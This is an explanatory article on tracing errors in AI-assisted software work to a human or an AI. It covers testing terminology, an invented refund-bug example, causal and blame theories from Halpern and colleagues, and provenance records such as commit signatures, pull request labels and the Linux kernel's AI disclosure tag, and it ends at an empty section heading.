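# Attributing errors to human or AI origin in AI-assisted work

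## What it means to trace an error to its origin

People increasingly produce work with AI systems. A programmer asks an agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as editing files and running tests) for a new feature, then changes part of what comes back. A doctor signs a consultation note that software drafted from a recording. When such work contains an error, someone usually wants to know whether the AI or the person made it. Tracing the error to its origin means identifying the step that introduced it and the person or AI system that took that step.

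Much of the evidence comes from software, where programmers keep detailed histories of their changes and agents have spread quickly. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) cites an estimate that, by early 2026, close to 30% of projects on GitHub, a large code-hosting site, had adopted coding agents, as had 76% of new projects.

### From introduction to detection

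*Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the entry syllabus of ISTQB, an international board that certifies software testers, gives the testers' standard account of how things go wrong. A person makes a mistake, the mistake leaves a defect in the work, and the defect may later, sometimes much later, cause a failure, meaning that the program visibly misbehaves. Some defects cause a failure every time the faulty code runs, others only in particular circumstances, and some never do. A defect can also be in a requirements document, and if nobody notices it, it often leads to defects in whatever people build from that document.

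The ISTQB syllabus traces failures back to human mistakes, which it explains by factors such as time pressure, tiredness and lack of training. AI agents fit that starting point badly. So "error" here means the flaw in the work itself (ISTQB would call it a defect), whoever or whatever introduced it.

An error may pass through several checks before anyone notices it, such as automated tests, review by colleagues or by another AI system, and a final approval. An escaped error is one that people find only after the work has passed its last check before use. The escape rate is the number of escaped errors divided by the total number of caught and escaped errors. If a team's checks catch 18 errors and its customers find 2 more, the escape rate is 2 in 20, or 10%. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* calls the share of defects caught the defect detection percentage. It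 is the number of defects found by one level of testing, divided by that number plus the defects found afterwards by any other means. Neither figure includes errors that nobody has found yet, and both are harder to calculate when people and AI systems share authorship.

### Commits, pull requests and merges

Software projects keep a history of changes to their files. Each recorded change, called a commit, contains the lines that someone added or removed, with a name, a date and a short message. A programmer who wants to alter a shared project usually makes several commits in a separate copy, called a branch. She then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring those commits into the main copy. Colleagues read it, comment and ask for changes. Somebody then rejects the proposal or merges it, which adds the changes to the main copy.

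According to GitHub's documentation page *Pull request merges*, an ordinary merge keeps every commit from the branch in the main history. A squash merge combines all the pull request's commits into one. This keeps the history short and readable, but the intermediate commits no longer appear separately in the main history.

GitHub writes a default message for the squashed commit, which can include the pull request's title, its description or the original commit messages, depending on the project's settings. The person who merges can edit it. If an agent made one commit on the branch and a person made another, this message may be the only place in the main history that still distinguishes the agent's work from the person's.

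### The refund bug

An invented example shows how these habits affect the search for an error's origin. An online shop wants to pass on the cost of card payments to customers. The written request is for a fee of 2% of the amount, with a minimum of 30 cents. It doesn't mention refunds, which the shop's existing code treats as payments with a negative amount.

| When | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
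| Week 0 | Agent | Writes the fee function, and tests that cover only positive amounts |
| Week 0 | Developer | Edits by hand how the function rounds to whole cents |
| Week 0 | AI reviewer and a person | Both approve the pull request; the developer squash merges the commits |
| Week 3 | Formatting bot | Rewrites the layout of the file without changing what the code does |
| Week 6 | Customer | Returns a $50 purchase and gets $49.70 back |
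| Week 6 | Second developer | Adds a guard: no fee when the amount is negative |

For a purchase of $50, the function correctly returns a fee of $1. For the refund, the amount is −$50, and 2% of that is −$1, which is below the minimum, so the function returns 30 cents and the shop keeps it. Every test passed throughout because the agent had tried only positive amounts.

By week 6 the file's history is a poor guide to where the error came from. The squash merge combined the agent's draft and the developer's edit in one commit, the bot has since changed most of the lines, and the fix added a guard without altering the calculation that went wrong.

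### Four questions in one

Asking whether the refund bug came from the AI or the developer combines four questions: when the error entered, who or what produced the faulty part, what caused it, and who is accountable for it.

Dating an error means choosing which step to count as its origin. The code was already wrong when the agent first wrote it. The bot reshaped the file in week 3 and the bug was found in week 6, but neither step introduced the error. A stricter reader could go back further and call the missing line about refunds in the request the real error. Testers are used to keeping such dates separate. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Advanced Level Test Management* (2024) suggests counting defects by the test level or iteration in which they were introduced, found and removed, with root cause as a separate item. Its list does not include the person or tool that wrote the faulty part.

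The missing item, production, is a matter of fact. The agent wrote the calculation, the developer rewrote the rounding inside it, and the bot moved both. An accurate record made at the time would settle only the question of who produced what.

The cause of the error involves more than who produced it. If the request had covered refunds, the agent would probably have handled them. If the agent had looked at how the shop stores refunds, or either reviewer had asked what happens to returns, the customer would probably have got $50. ISTQB defines a root cause as a fundamental reason for the occurrence of a problem. All of these omissions could fit that definition, and choosing among them requires a theory of causation.

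Who is responsible for the bug depends on rules people set in advance. Hora and colleagues classified 281 policies on AI contributions, nearly all from popular open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. In 43.4% of the policies, the maintainers hold the human contributor responsible for the submission. The rest don't address responsibility. The maintainers of Mastodon, a social network, call the human contributor "the sole party responsible", so under their rule the developer is responsible for the refund bug even if the agent typed all of it.

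The maintainers of Requests, a Python library, require contributors who used AI tools to take full ownership of every line and to remove any tag that names a tool as co-author. This makes it clear who is responsible for an error, but it removes evidence of whether the contributor or the tool produced it.

### What the origin decides

The guard in week 6 fixed one function. If the next request also leaves out refunds, the same kind of bug may well appear elsewhere. ISTQB recommends root cause analysis for this reason, to remove the causes of problems and not just their obvious symptoms. The right repair for the refund bug depends on its cause. If the agent tends to ignore how the surrounding code works, the shop needs a different model or a better way of showing the agent that code. If the shop's requests lack detail, whoever writes them has to spell out cases like returns and cancellations.

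If the review is at fault, somebody other than the agent should choose the test cases. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that an AI-written test can repeat a wrong assumption in the code and still pass. They add that their survey of reviewers cannot show that such tests are less reliable in general.

A single bug is rarely enough to show which repair is needed. In the procedure ISTQB outlines, analysts start with a set of defects, look for clusters among them, and only then look for root causes. They can cluster defects by origin only if someone has established the origin of each one.

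Tracing errors to their origin also helps show whether checking keeps pace with delegated work. Suppose the shop's customers report twice as many bugs after it adopts agents. The number of reports alone doesn't show whether the agents make more errors per change, the shop makes twice as many changes with the same number of errors in each, or reviewers miss more errors because they have more to read.

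Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared agent-authored and human-authored pull requests within the same projects. The agent-authored ones frequently got no review, and the reviews they did get came mostly from other agents or from agents and people together. Visible human participation was similar overall for both kinds, but much more of the exchange on agent-authored requests went into steering the agent. Duma and colleagues therefore advise caution in reading ordinary review statistics as a sign of human oversight. Of the two approvals on record for the refund bug, one came from a machine, and the record doesn't show how closely the person who gave the other one looked.

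### Authorship comes in degrees

Errors are harder to trace when a piece of work has more than one author. Rahman and colleagues describe the authorship of pull requests as "no longer binary". A person may have written the change alone or with AI help, generated it from a prompt, revised it by hand after generation, or left an agent to produce it inside the project. Reviewers rarely know how each line was produced. They infer it, as *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also describes, from the contributor's disclosures and replies, the description, the tests, the commit history and signs that somebody adapted the code by hand. Rahman and colleagues call the reviewer's conclusion "perceived authorship" and distinguish it from how each line was actually produced.

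A survey asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. Most had reviewed at least ten AI-authored ones, and 64.9% reported lower initial trust in them. The technical reasons for stopping a review barely differed. For example, 47.7% cited missing or weak tests for human-authored requests and 46.9% for AI-authored ones. But respondents cited unclear ownership about twice as often for AI-authored requests (29.3%) as for human-authored ones (14.6%).

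The respondents also picked the documents they would most like to have before starting a review. The share who wanted a summary of what the AI generated and what a person edited rose from 11.7% for human-authored requests to 35.6% for AI-authored ones. The share who wanted a commitment from the submitter to explain and maintain the change rose from 16.3% to 33.9%. Many reviewers evidently felt they lacked information about both how the change was produced and who would be responsible for it.

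These are questionnaire answers, though, and the human-authored version of each question always came first, which may have sharpened the contrast. In an experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite, Singh and colleagues varied the label on a proposed code revision shown to 385 developers and found no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted it. The survey is decent evidence of what reviewers want to know but weaker evidence of how they act.

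Even the definitions of human and AI authorship overlap. Rahman and colleagues count a pull request as human-authored if a person remains the primary decision-maker, and as AI-authored if an AI system produced a substantial part of it. The refund change meets both definitions, because the agent wrote most of it and the developer decided what to keep, what to edit and when to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* defines a human-authored pull request as one whose primary author and accountable decision-maker appears to be a person, so a single label covers both who produced the change and who is responsible for it.

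Some projects instead ask contributors how much of the work AI did. Hora and colleagues found several that use three levels. Kornia's levels are human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated, and its maintainers admit that the line between the last two is fuzzy and promise not to penalize anyone over it. The PicoClaw project separates "fully" from "mostly" AI-generated work by whether the contributor made significant modifications. The refund change is AI-generated on Kornia's scale, but its level on PicoClaw's depends on whether a new rounding rule counts as a significant modification.

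Contributors may not be able to say which parts of the work are theirs and which are the AI's. Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026), in *Choose Your Own Adventure*, interviewed eight developers, all in their twenties, who described trouble telling AI-generated code from their own. Commits were too coarse to separate the two. One developer tried to commit after every change the model made, but found it annoying and often forgot. The developers disagreed about whether the origin of code should matter to a reviewer. One did not mind where working code came from, while others said they would use the history of prompts to find the parts most likely to contain errors.

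Eight people are a small sample, but the difficulty they describe does not depend on how many people report it. When hand edits and generated lines mix in a file before anyone commits them, they are hard to separate later. The developer's rounding edit stayed separate, in its own commit, until the squash merge.

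## Theories of when a person or an AI system caused an error

Lawyers have a simple test of whether an act caused a harm, which is to ask whether the harm would have happened without the act. If it would not have, the act is a but-for cause. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, in which people sue for compensation. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, has been trying to fix problems with the test since 2001.

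Nearly everything that led to the refund bug passes the but-for test. If the request had said that refunds carry no fee, the agent would probably have left refunds alone. If the agent had guarded against negative amounts, the customer would have got the full $50. If it had written a test that expected no fee on a refund, the test would have failed before anyone merged the code. If the human reviewer had asked about returns and withheld approval, the shop would not have merged the code. The shop's old habit of storing refunds as negative payments and the customer's decision to send the goods back are also but-for causes.

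The test rules out the developer's rounding edit as a cause of the error, since the function returns 30 cents for a refund however it rounds. It also rules out the formatting bot. But it gives no reason to choose among the remaining causes, which include both the agent's work and people's.

### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose the refund page, which the developer wrote by hand, also has a fault, so that the shop keeps the larger of the fee and 30 cents. If someone corrects only the agent's function or only the page, the customer still gets $49.70. Neither fault passes the test, so by that test nobody caused the shortfall. Halpern's example of the same problem is a forest fire that starts when an arsonist drops a match just as lightning strikes. Either alone would have started the fire.

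The test also fails when the same harm would have happened anyway, and this failure matters more for AI-assisted work. Suppose that, without an agent, the developer would have written the fee function herself and made the same mistake. The customer would have lost 30 cents either way, so the agent's code is not a but-for cause of the loss, even though it is the code that took the money. Philosophers call this preemption. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an example in which Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have been broken without it.

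### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with both cases by putting the story into a structural causal model, which has variables, equations and interventions.

The variables describe what happened in the shop with two faults. F is 1 if the agent's function charges refunds, P is 1 if the developer's page keeps at least 30 cents, and S is 1 if the customer comes up short. Each is 0 otherwise.

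Equations state how some variables depend on others. Here S = max(F, P), so the customer is shortchanged if either fault is present. Each equation works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. Changing F can change S, but changing S by mailing the customer the missing 30 cents doesn't repair the function.

An intervention sets one variable by hand and recomputes the rest. To work out what would have happened "if the agent had written the function correctly", the modeler sets F to 0, changes nothing else by hand and recomputes S. Anything the modeler treats as background, such as the customer's decision to return the goods, cannot count as a cause.

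Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), use such models to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. In plain words, a fact X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Some change in the surrounding circumstances makes X decisive. Under the changed circumstances, the outcome disappears if X is different and remains if X is as it was. It must still remain if only some of the circumstances change, or if any step on the path from X to the outcome goes back to what it actually was.
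3. X contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise "dropping a match and sneezing" would count as the cause of a fire.

With two faults, the agent's function meets the definition because, if the developer's page were correct (P = 0), the customer would come up short if F were 1 but not if F were 0. The same argument works for the page, so both are causes.

Suppose an agent wrote a faulty function, and the developer would have made the same mistake if the agent hadn't. The model must include a variable A for whether the agent writes the faulty function and a variable D for whether the developer does, where D is 1 exactly when A is 0. The agent wrote it, so A is 1 and D is 0. If D is held at 0 and A is set to 0, the error disappears, so the agent's code is a cause. The developer's code isn't a cause because it was never written.

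Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later tightened the definition. The analyst may keep circumstances as they actually were but may no longer change them. The agent still caused the error that the developer would otherwise have made. But when either of two faults alone would leave the customer short, neither is now a cause on its own, because correcting one while the other stays in place still leaves the customer short. The pair together is the cause, and each fault is "part of a cause". All versions of the definition agree about but-for causes, so the four causes of the original refund bug stay on the list.

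The same paper gives an example in which two companies dump unequal amounts of pollution into a river and the fish die. A software equivalent is a web page that times out after the agent's code adds 100 milliseconds and the developer's adds 60. If the limit is 120 milliseconds, each is a but-for cause. If it is 80, only the agent's code is a cause under the 2015 definition, because the page would have timed out without the developer's code. If it is 50, the two are a cause only together. So whether the developer's code is a cause depends on a limit that somebody else may have set, even though the code is the same in each case.

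Halpern admits that he knows no convincing argument that any definition is the "right" one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) says that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account. For someone investigating an error, the choice of definition probably matters less than the choice of model. If an analyst's model of the refund bug has no variable for the request, the request cannot be a cause in that model. Halpern's 2014 review presents this dependence on the model as an advantage, because it moves the argument to which model describes the situation better.

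The model also needs a variable that distinguishes the candidate causes. Suppose the agent and the developer had each written a faulty fee function, in separate files, and the checkout page called only one of them. Nobody could show that the agent's function was the cause without knowing which file the page called. Halpern compares this to a shooting in which the side where the bullet entered shows who fired it. The theory can use such evidence only if someone has preserved it.

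Even a good variable may not separate the person's contribution from the machine's. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper, describes how AI systems influence goals and constraints through suggestions and clarifying questions, well before a finished product exists. If the person who wrote the shop's request had drafted it with a chatbot, the request would no longer be a purely human cause.

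### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Under all these definitions, something either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, added degrees of responsibility. A factor's degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive and has degree 1.

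In the shop with two faults, the agent's function becomes decisive after one change, correcting the developer's page. So k = 1, and the function's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The page's degree is also 1/2, by the same reasoning.

These halves aren't shares of the fault, because degrees don't have to add up to 1. In the original refund bug, the request, the code, the missing test and the approval are each already decisive, so each has degree 1 and the total is 4. The agent's code also has degree 1 in the story where the developer would have made the same mistake, because the calculation doesn't require changing what she actually did.

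Halpern's review narrows the list of causes by ranking how normal different situations are. An event counts as a cause only if the imagined situation that shows its effect is at least as normal as what really happened. If a patient goes untreated in a hospital with 100 doctors, any of them could have treated him, but only his assigned doctor is a cause, because doctors don't normally treat other doctors' patients. Likewise, the shop's other programmers are not causes of the refund bug, although they could have read the pull request and didn't.

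A team can also use norms to choose among the four causes. If the shop requires a refund test for every payment function, the missing test stands out. The request's failure to mention refunds is unremarkable if the shop's requests are always this brief. Halpern concedes that this gives the modeler a great deal of freedom, since the modeler can remove any cause from the list by choosing a convenient ranking. A team using norms this way should write them down before a bug appears.

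Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman who fired it has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

Suppose the human reviewer of the fee function thought there was a 10% chance that it would charge refunds. Her approval is decisive if the function has this fault and irrelevant if it doesn't, so her degree of blame is 0.1. Chockler and Halpern also allow the calculation to use what someone should have known instead of what they believed. Their example is a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, although the medical literature documents the danger. If anyone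 who approves a change to payments should check how the shop stores refunds, the reviewer should have been nearly certain of the fault, and her blame is close to 1.

The same calculation is possible for the agent, but "what it knew" is vaguer. A log may show that the agent never opened the file where the shop handles refunds. Whether it should have depends on the standard people set for agents, and whoever applies the theory has to choose that standard.

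### Alternatives, costs and groups

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the action with something else the party could have done. They take the probability of the bad outcome given the action, subtract its probability given the alternative, and count a negative result as 0. They then discount the difference if the alternative would have cost more:

blameworthiness = difference in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

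N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost matter less. Say a quick approval lets a bug like this through 10% of the time, and a careful reading, which takes an hour longer, lets it through 2% of the time. The difference is 0.08, so with N at four hours, the blameworthiness of the quick approval is 0.08 × (4 − 1)/4 = 0.06. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blameworthiness is the largest value among them.

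Judging blame by how much difference each person expected their own choice to make works badly for groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects that at least ten others will, so each reasonably believes that his own choice makes no difference, and his individual blameworthiness is close to 0. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the blame of the whole group, from what it could have achieved by coordinating and at what cost. They then divide that blame among the members with the Shapley value, a game theory formula that averages how much each member adds to the total across every order in which the members could join.

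Suppose, ignoring cost, that in the refund bug a more careful agent would have cut the chance of the error by 4 percentage points, a more careful developer by 6, and both together by 8. The developer adds 6 points if she is counted first and 4 if she is counted after the agent, an average of 5. The agent adds 4 points if counted first and 2 if counted after the developer, an average of 3. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these averages are shares, because they add up to the group's 8 points.

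### Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's framework for people and AI

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to both approaches. They argue that the Shapley value may put more blame on whoever contributes more to the task, which can clash with people's intuitions about collaboration. They also argue that earlier methods measure blame by real-world probabilities but should measure it by what an AI system ought to know and do.

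I find neither objection fully convincing as a criticism of the earlier work.

Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to measure how much each party could have done to prevent the outcome, not how much work it did. In the example above, the agent gets the smaller share even though it wrote most of the function. Chockler and Halpern had already allowed for what a party should have known. The 2024 framework adds the expectation that an AI should always consider asking a person for help.

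Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's framework covers systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the others for a person. They measure such a system's overall blameworthiness as the increase in the probability of a wrong decision compared with people deciding every case, discounted for the effort saved. For a single error, they ask whether people working alone would have made it too. If so, they call the error "inevitable", and otherwise "avoidable".

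Qi, Schölkopf and Jin hold the person responsible only for inevitable errors that the AI flagged. They hold the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism responsible for all other errors, including inevitable ones the AI didn't flag, although a flag would have changed nothing. They acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive and defend it by appealing to the standard they expect of AI.

Their first case study used essays by eighth-graders, each scored by two human graders, and replaced one of the graders with GPT-4. They then measured how well the combined grades agreed with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.478, and they report the blameworthiness as 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. But their definition requires a different comparison. Two human graders also disagree with each other, and the study gives no matching figure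 for them, so 0.522 measures the distance from perfect agreement and not the harm done by using GPT-4.

The other case study uses 5,863 chest X-rays, labeled as pneumonia or normal. A stronger image-recognition model stood in for the doctor, and a weaker one acted as the AI, passing uncertain cases to the stronger model. The F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.896 for the stand-in doctor alone and 0.831 for the combined system.

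The combined system made 158 errors, of which 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. If responsibility requires that the AI made a difference, the AI and the designers are responsible for 73 errors, or 46%. Under the framework's rules, they are responsible for 156, or 99%. The difference is the 83 inevitable, unflagged errors, which the framework includes because it expects the AI to have asked for help.

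Responsibility for the refund bug depends on what counts as "flagged". Assume again that the developer would have made the same mistake alone, so that the error is inevitable. If sending every pull request to a human reviewer, as the shop does, counts as a flag, the person is responsible. If a flag has to be a specific warning about refunds, which the agent didn't give, the agent and its designers are responsible. A pull request that goes through a draft, an edit and two reviews is also a sequence of decisions, a case that Qi, Schölkopf and Jin leave to future research.

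*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends degrees of responsibility to systems that involve chance, and studies how agents should act if they weigh expected rewards against the responsibility they may incur.

### Compared with what?

All these theories compare what happened with an alternative, but they choose the alternative differently. Halpern and Pearl's definition allows any alternative that removes the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the alternative that gives the highest blame. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin always use people working without AI. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) places an agent on a scale between the best and worst possible ways of pursuing the same goal.

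The choice of alternative in a but-for test is easy to miss when a variable has only two values, but an agent's contribution has at least three: faulty code, correct code, or no agent. In the story where the developer would have made the same mistake, the agent's code failed the but-for test because the alternative was no agent. If the alternative is an agent that writes correct code, the developer never writes her own version, the customer gets $50, and the agent's faulty code is an ordinary but-for cause. Much of the puzzle about preemption in AI-assisted work is a disagreement about which alternative to use.

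Here is the refund bug against four of them, with an assumption about each:

| Compared with | Customer's refund | What caused the error |
|---|---|---|
| A careful programmer who checks how the shop stores refunds | $50 | The agent's code |
| The same developer alone, making the same assumption | $49.70 | Not the use of the agent |
| A better model that reads the payments code | $50 | The agent's code, and the choice of model |
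| The same agent with a request that mentions refunds | $50 | The request |

Two people can agree on every fact about a bug and still disagree about whether the AI caused it, because one compares the AI with a careful programmer and the other with the actual developer on a busy afternoon.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A shop deciding whether to keep using the agent should compare it with its own developers, including their usual mistakes, because they would otherwise do the work. For questions of fault, the careful programmer is closer to the law's "reasonable person", the standard by which courts often judge conduct in tort cases. For choosing a supplier, the right comparison is with the better model, limited to models the shop could have bought in week 0. Models improve quickly, so if the comparison is always with the newest one, almost any old error will eventually look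 like the result of a bad choice of model.

People seem to judge humans and AI systems differently in such cases. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. When a team made a morally serious mistake and it was unclear who was responsible, participants assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another human. This held even when they imagined themselves on the team. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a scenario in which a human and an AI hacked bank accounts, with one giving the instruction and the other carrying it out. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI in either role.

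These were imagined scenarios about moral wrongs, and a pricing bug may not provoke the same reaction. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on an investigator's first impression of who caused an error. That judgment may also depend on which candidates the investigator can choose from. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some of it to the AI and when they can't.

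The comparisons also differ in how easy they are to check. The shop can give the agent the original request twenty times, then another twenty times with a sentence about refunds added, and count how often the bug appears. It can do the same with another model. It cannot run this test on the developer, because she now knows about refunds. It can look at how she handled negative amounts in older code, or give the task to a colleague who hasn't heard about the bug, but either gives only an estimate. So the claim that she would have made the same mistake, which does most to excuse the AI, is also the hardest to test.

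## Records of authorship made while the work is done

To explain an error, people first need to know who or what produced the faulty part. They can reconstruct this afterwards, which is often difficult, or keep a provenance record, a log made during the work that shows who or what produced each part.

The table lists the main kinds from coarse to fine, with what each could have preserved about the refund bug.

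| Record | What it could preserve about the refund bug | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a commit | The agent's name on its draft | A squash merge, a user setting, an edited message |
| Label on a pull request | That AI had some part in the change | Nobody applies it, or people change the code after merging |
| Marker for each line | The agent beside the fee calculation, the developer beside the rounding | Copying and pasting, or a bot that rewrites the layout |
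| Log of each changed byte | Which characters each of them put into a shared line | Work in tools that the log doesn't cover |
| Session transcript | The prompt, and the files the agent opened | Deleted chats, or edits made outside the session |

### Signatures on commits

A signature explicitly marks AI involvement. Some agents commit under their own account, while others add a line to the commit message. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default adds a "Co-Authored-By" line to every commit it helps make. The line names the model that made the commit, according to a guide on the programming site VelvetShark, updated in November 2026.

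An attribution line in a commit shows that an agent took part, but not which parts of the commit it wrote. Users can also remove or change the line. Claude Code has separate attribution settings for commits and pull requests, and a user can empty either one or put other text in it (Velazquez, *You can disable AI attribution in Claude Code commits*, 2026). OpenAI's Codex CLI has a similar setting, and an example in Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) keeps the signature for automated pipelines but removes it in a mode called "explore". One developer using one agent could therefore leave both signed and unsigned commits in the same project.

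*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. A jump in commits that name Copilot could therefore reflect a new default rather than more use of AI.

### Labels on pull requests

A label on a pull request survives a squash merge, because GitHub keeps the request's page. But the label covers the whole request, and Horikawa and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish who wrote each commit or who changed the code later. They cite a study of Claude Code's pull requests in which 45.1% of merged requests were changed further, including to fix bugs.

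A missing AI label is unreliable evidence of human work. AIDev is a large dataset of pull requests by AI agents, with others labeled as human-written for comparison. Of 6,618 pull requests labeled as human-written, 5.0% contained explicit agent identifiers.

Sometimes nobody can determine whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, judging it likely to be AI-generated. Its commits had no agent signature, and the contributor said that AI tools had only done autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but Horikawa and colleagues conclude that the available evidence isn't enough to tell which account is correct.

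### How much signatures miss

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories for traces of AI agents. They looked for bot accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags on authors' names and the configuration files that agents read.

In the October 2025 copy of the archive, bot accounts and message signatures together identified 850,157 Claude Code commits. Bot accounts alone identified 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. A researcher who looked only for bot accounts would have counted the other 822,003 as human work.

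Even the combined figure is a lower bound, because a commit leaves neither trace if its author has switched off the signature. In the April 2026 copy, 36.4% of the 21,078 projects with Claude configuration files had no commit with a Claude signature. Some of those projects may never have used the agent, and others may have used it without leaving a signature.

Some matches are also false. Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand and found that all 92 sampled bot-account matches in each copy were correct. Pooled across agents, 75.0% of the sampled message-signature matches were correct in the October copy and 90.5% in the April copy.

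Commits and pull requests also give very different pictures of which agents people use. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 identifiable commits in the archive, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. The commit search found 37 of the 84,704 repositories in which AIDev recorded Codex. A count based on pull requests misses 79% of the repositories where the commit search found Claude Code.

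Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how people use the tools. Codex works in the cloud, and its changes arrive through squash-merged pull requests that erase the agent's name from the commits, while Claude Code commits directly.

Whether a study uses pull requests or commits also affects what kind of work it covers. Khosravani and Mockus compared the two sources for a single agent, Devin, which appears often in both. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. Differences between two agents' errors could therefore easily come from differences in their tasks.

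### The Linux kernel's tag

In early 2026, the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began asking contributors to record their own AI use in an "Assisted-by" line that named the tool and the model version.

In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, cut this to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. In a mailing-list reply, Chehab (2026) quotes the developer Theodore Ts'o, who added that some people might be using unreleased models whose names weren't public. The shorter line still gave reviewers a warning, but it removed the model name, which an investigator would need to find out whether one model makes a certain mistake more often than another.

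Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the tag that month in the thread *Re: [PATCH] Documentation* (2026). He wanted to know when someone had used a language model so that he could review the patch accordingly.

Few contributors used the tag to disclose AI use. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports a count by LWN, a Linux news site, which found the tag on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the 7.3 development cycle, about 10%. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their AI use, partly for fear of a backlash. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models.

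His guess was about people rather than patches, but if 90% of patches involved AI and every tag was accurate, AI would have contributed to 80 of every 90 untagged patches. Even if only half of patches involved AI, the figure would be 40 in 90. A reviewer could therefore infer very little from a missing tag.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that an annual meeting of about 30 kernel developers agreed on October 8, 2026 to drop the tag, and that Kroah-Hartman now supports its removal. The latest version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* has no section on tagging. It still forbids AI agents from adding "Signed-off-by", the line with which a person certifies the right to submit the code, and it makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and for the contribution as a whole. The kernel therefore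 has no general record of whether an error came from a person or an AI.

AI may also contribute to a patch after its author has submitted it. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that kernel developers have secured a budget to use Meta's models for reviewing patches and for writing and editing commit messages.

### Markers for each line

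Git, which most projects use to keep their history, can show who last committed each line of a file. But it can't show whether a person, an AI system or both made the change, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes. Several companies have drafted an open format to fill that gap. The draft is *Agent Trace* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's agent Jules among the supporters.

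Each record made by the open-source tool agentdiff contains an ID, a time, the tool that made the change and, for every file, the line ranges and the conversations behind them. With Git AI, a similar tool, supported agents report exactly which lines they wrote. Its developers reject the approach of authorship detectors, which guess whether code is AI-generated from how it looks.

This works only if the agent reports the lines it writes. If the shop's developer asks a chatbot in her browser for a rounding rule and pastes in the answer, no agent reports those lines, and the tool will probably count them as hers.

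Rewriting commits or code can also break the link between a record and the lines it describes. After a squash merge, a record filed under an old commit's ID no longer matches a commit in the branch's history. agentdiff avoids this by giving each record its own ID, but line numbers can still change. After the formatting bot rewrote the fee function in week 3, the agent's lines 12 to 15 might have become lines 20 to 28, and a tool would have to work out which new lines correspond to which old ones.

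### Google's byte-level study

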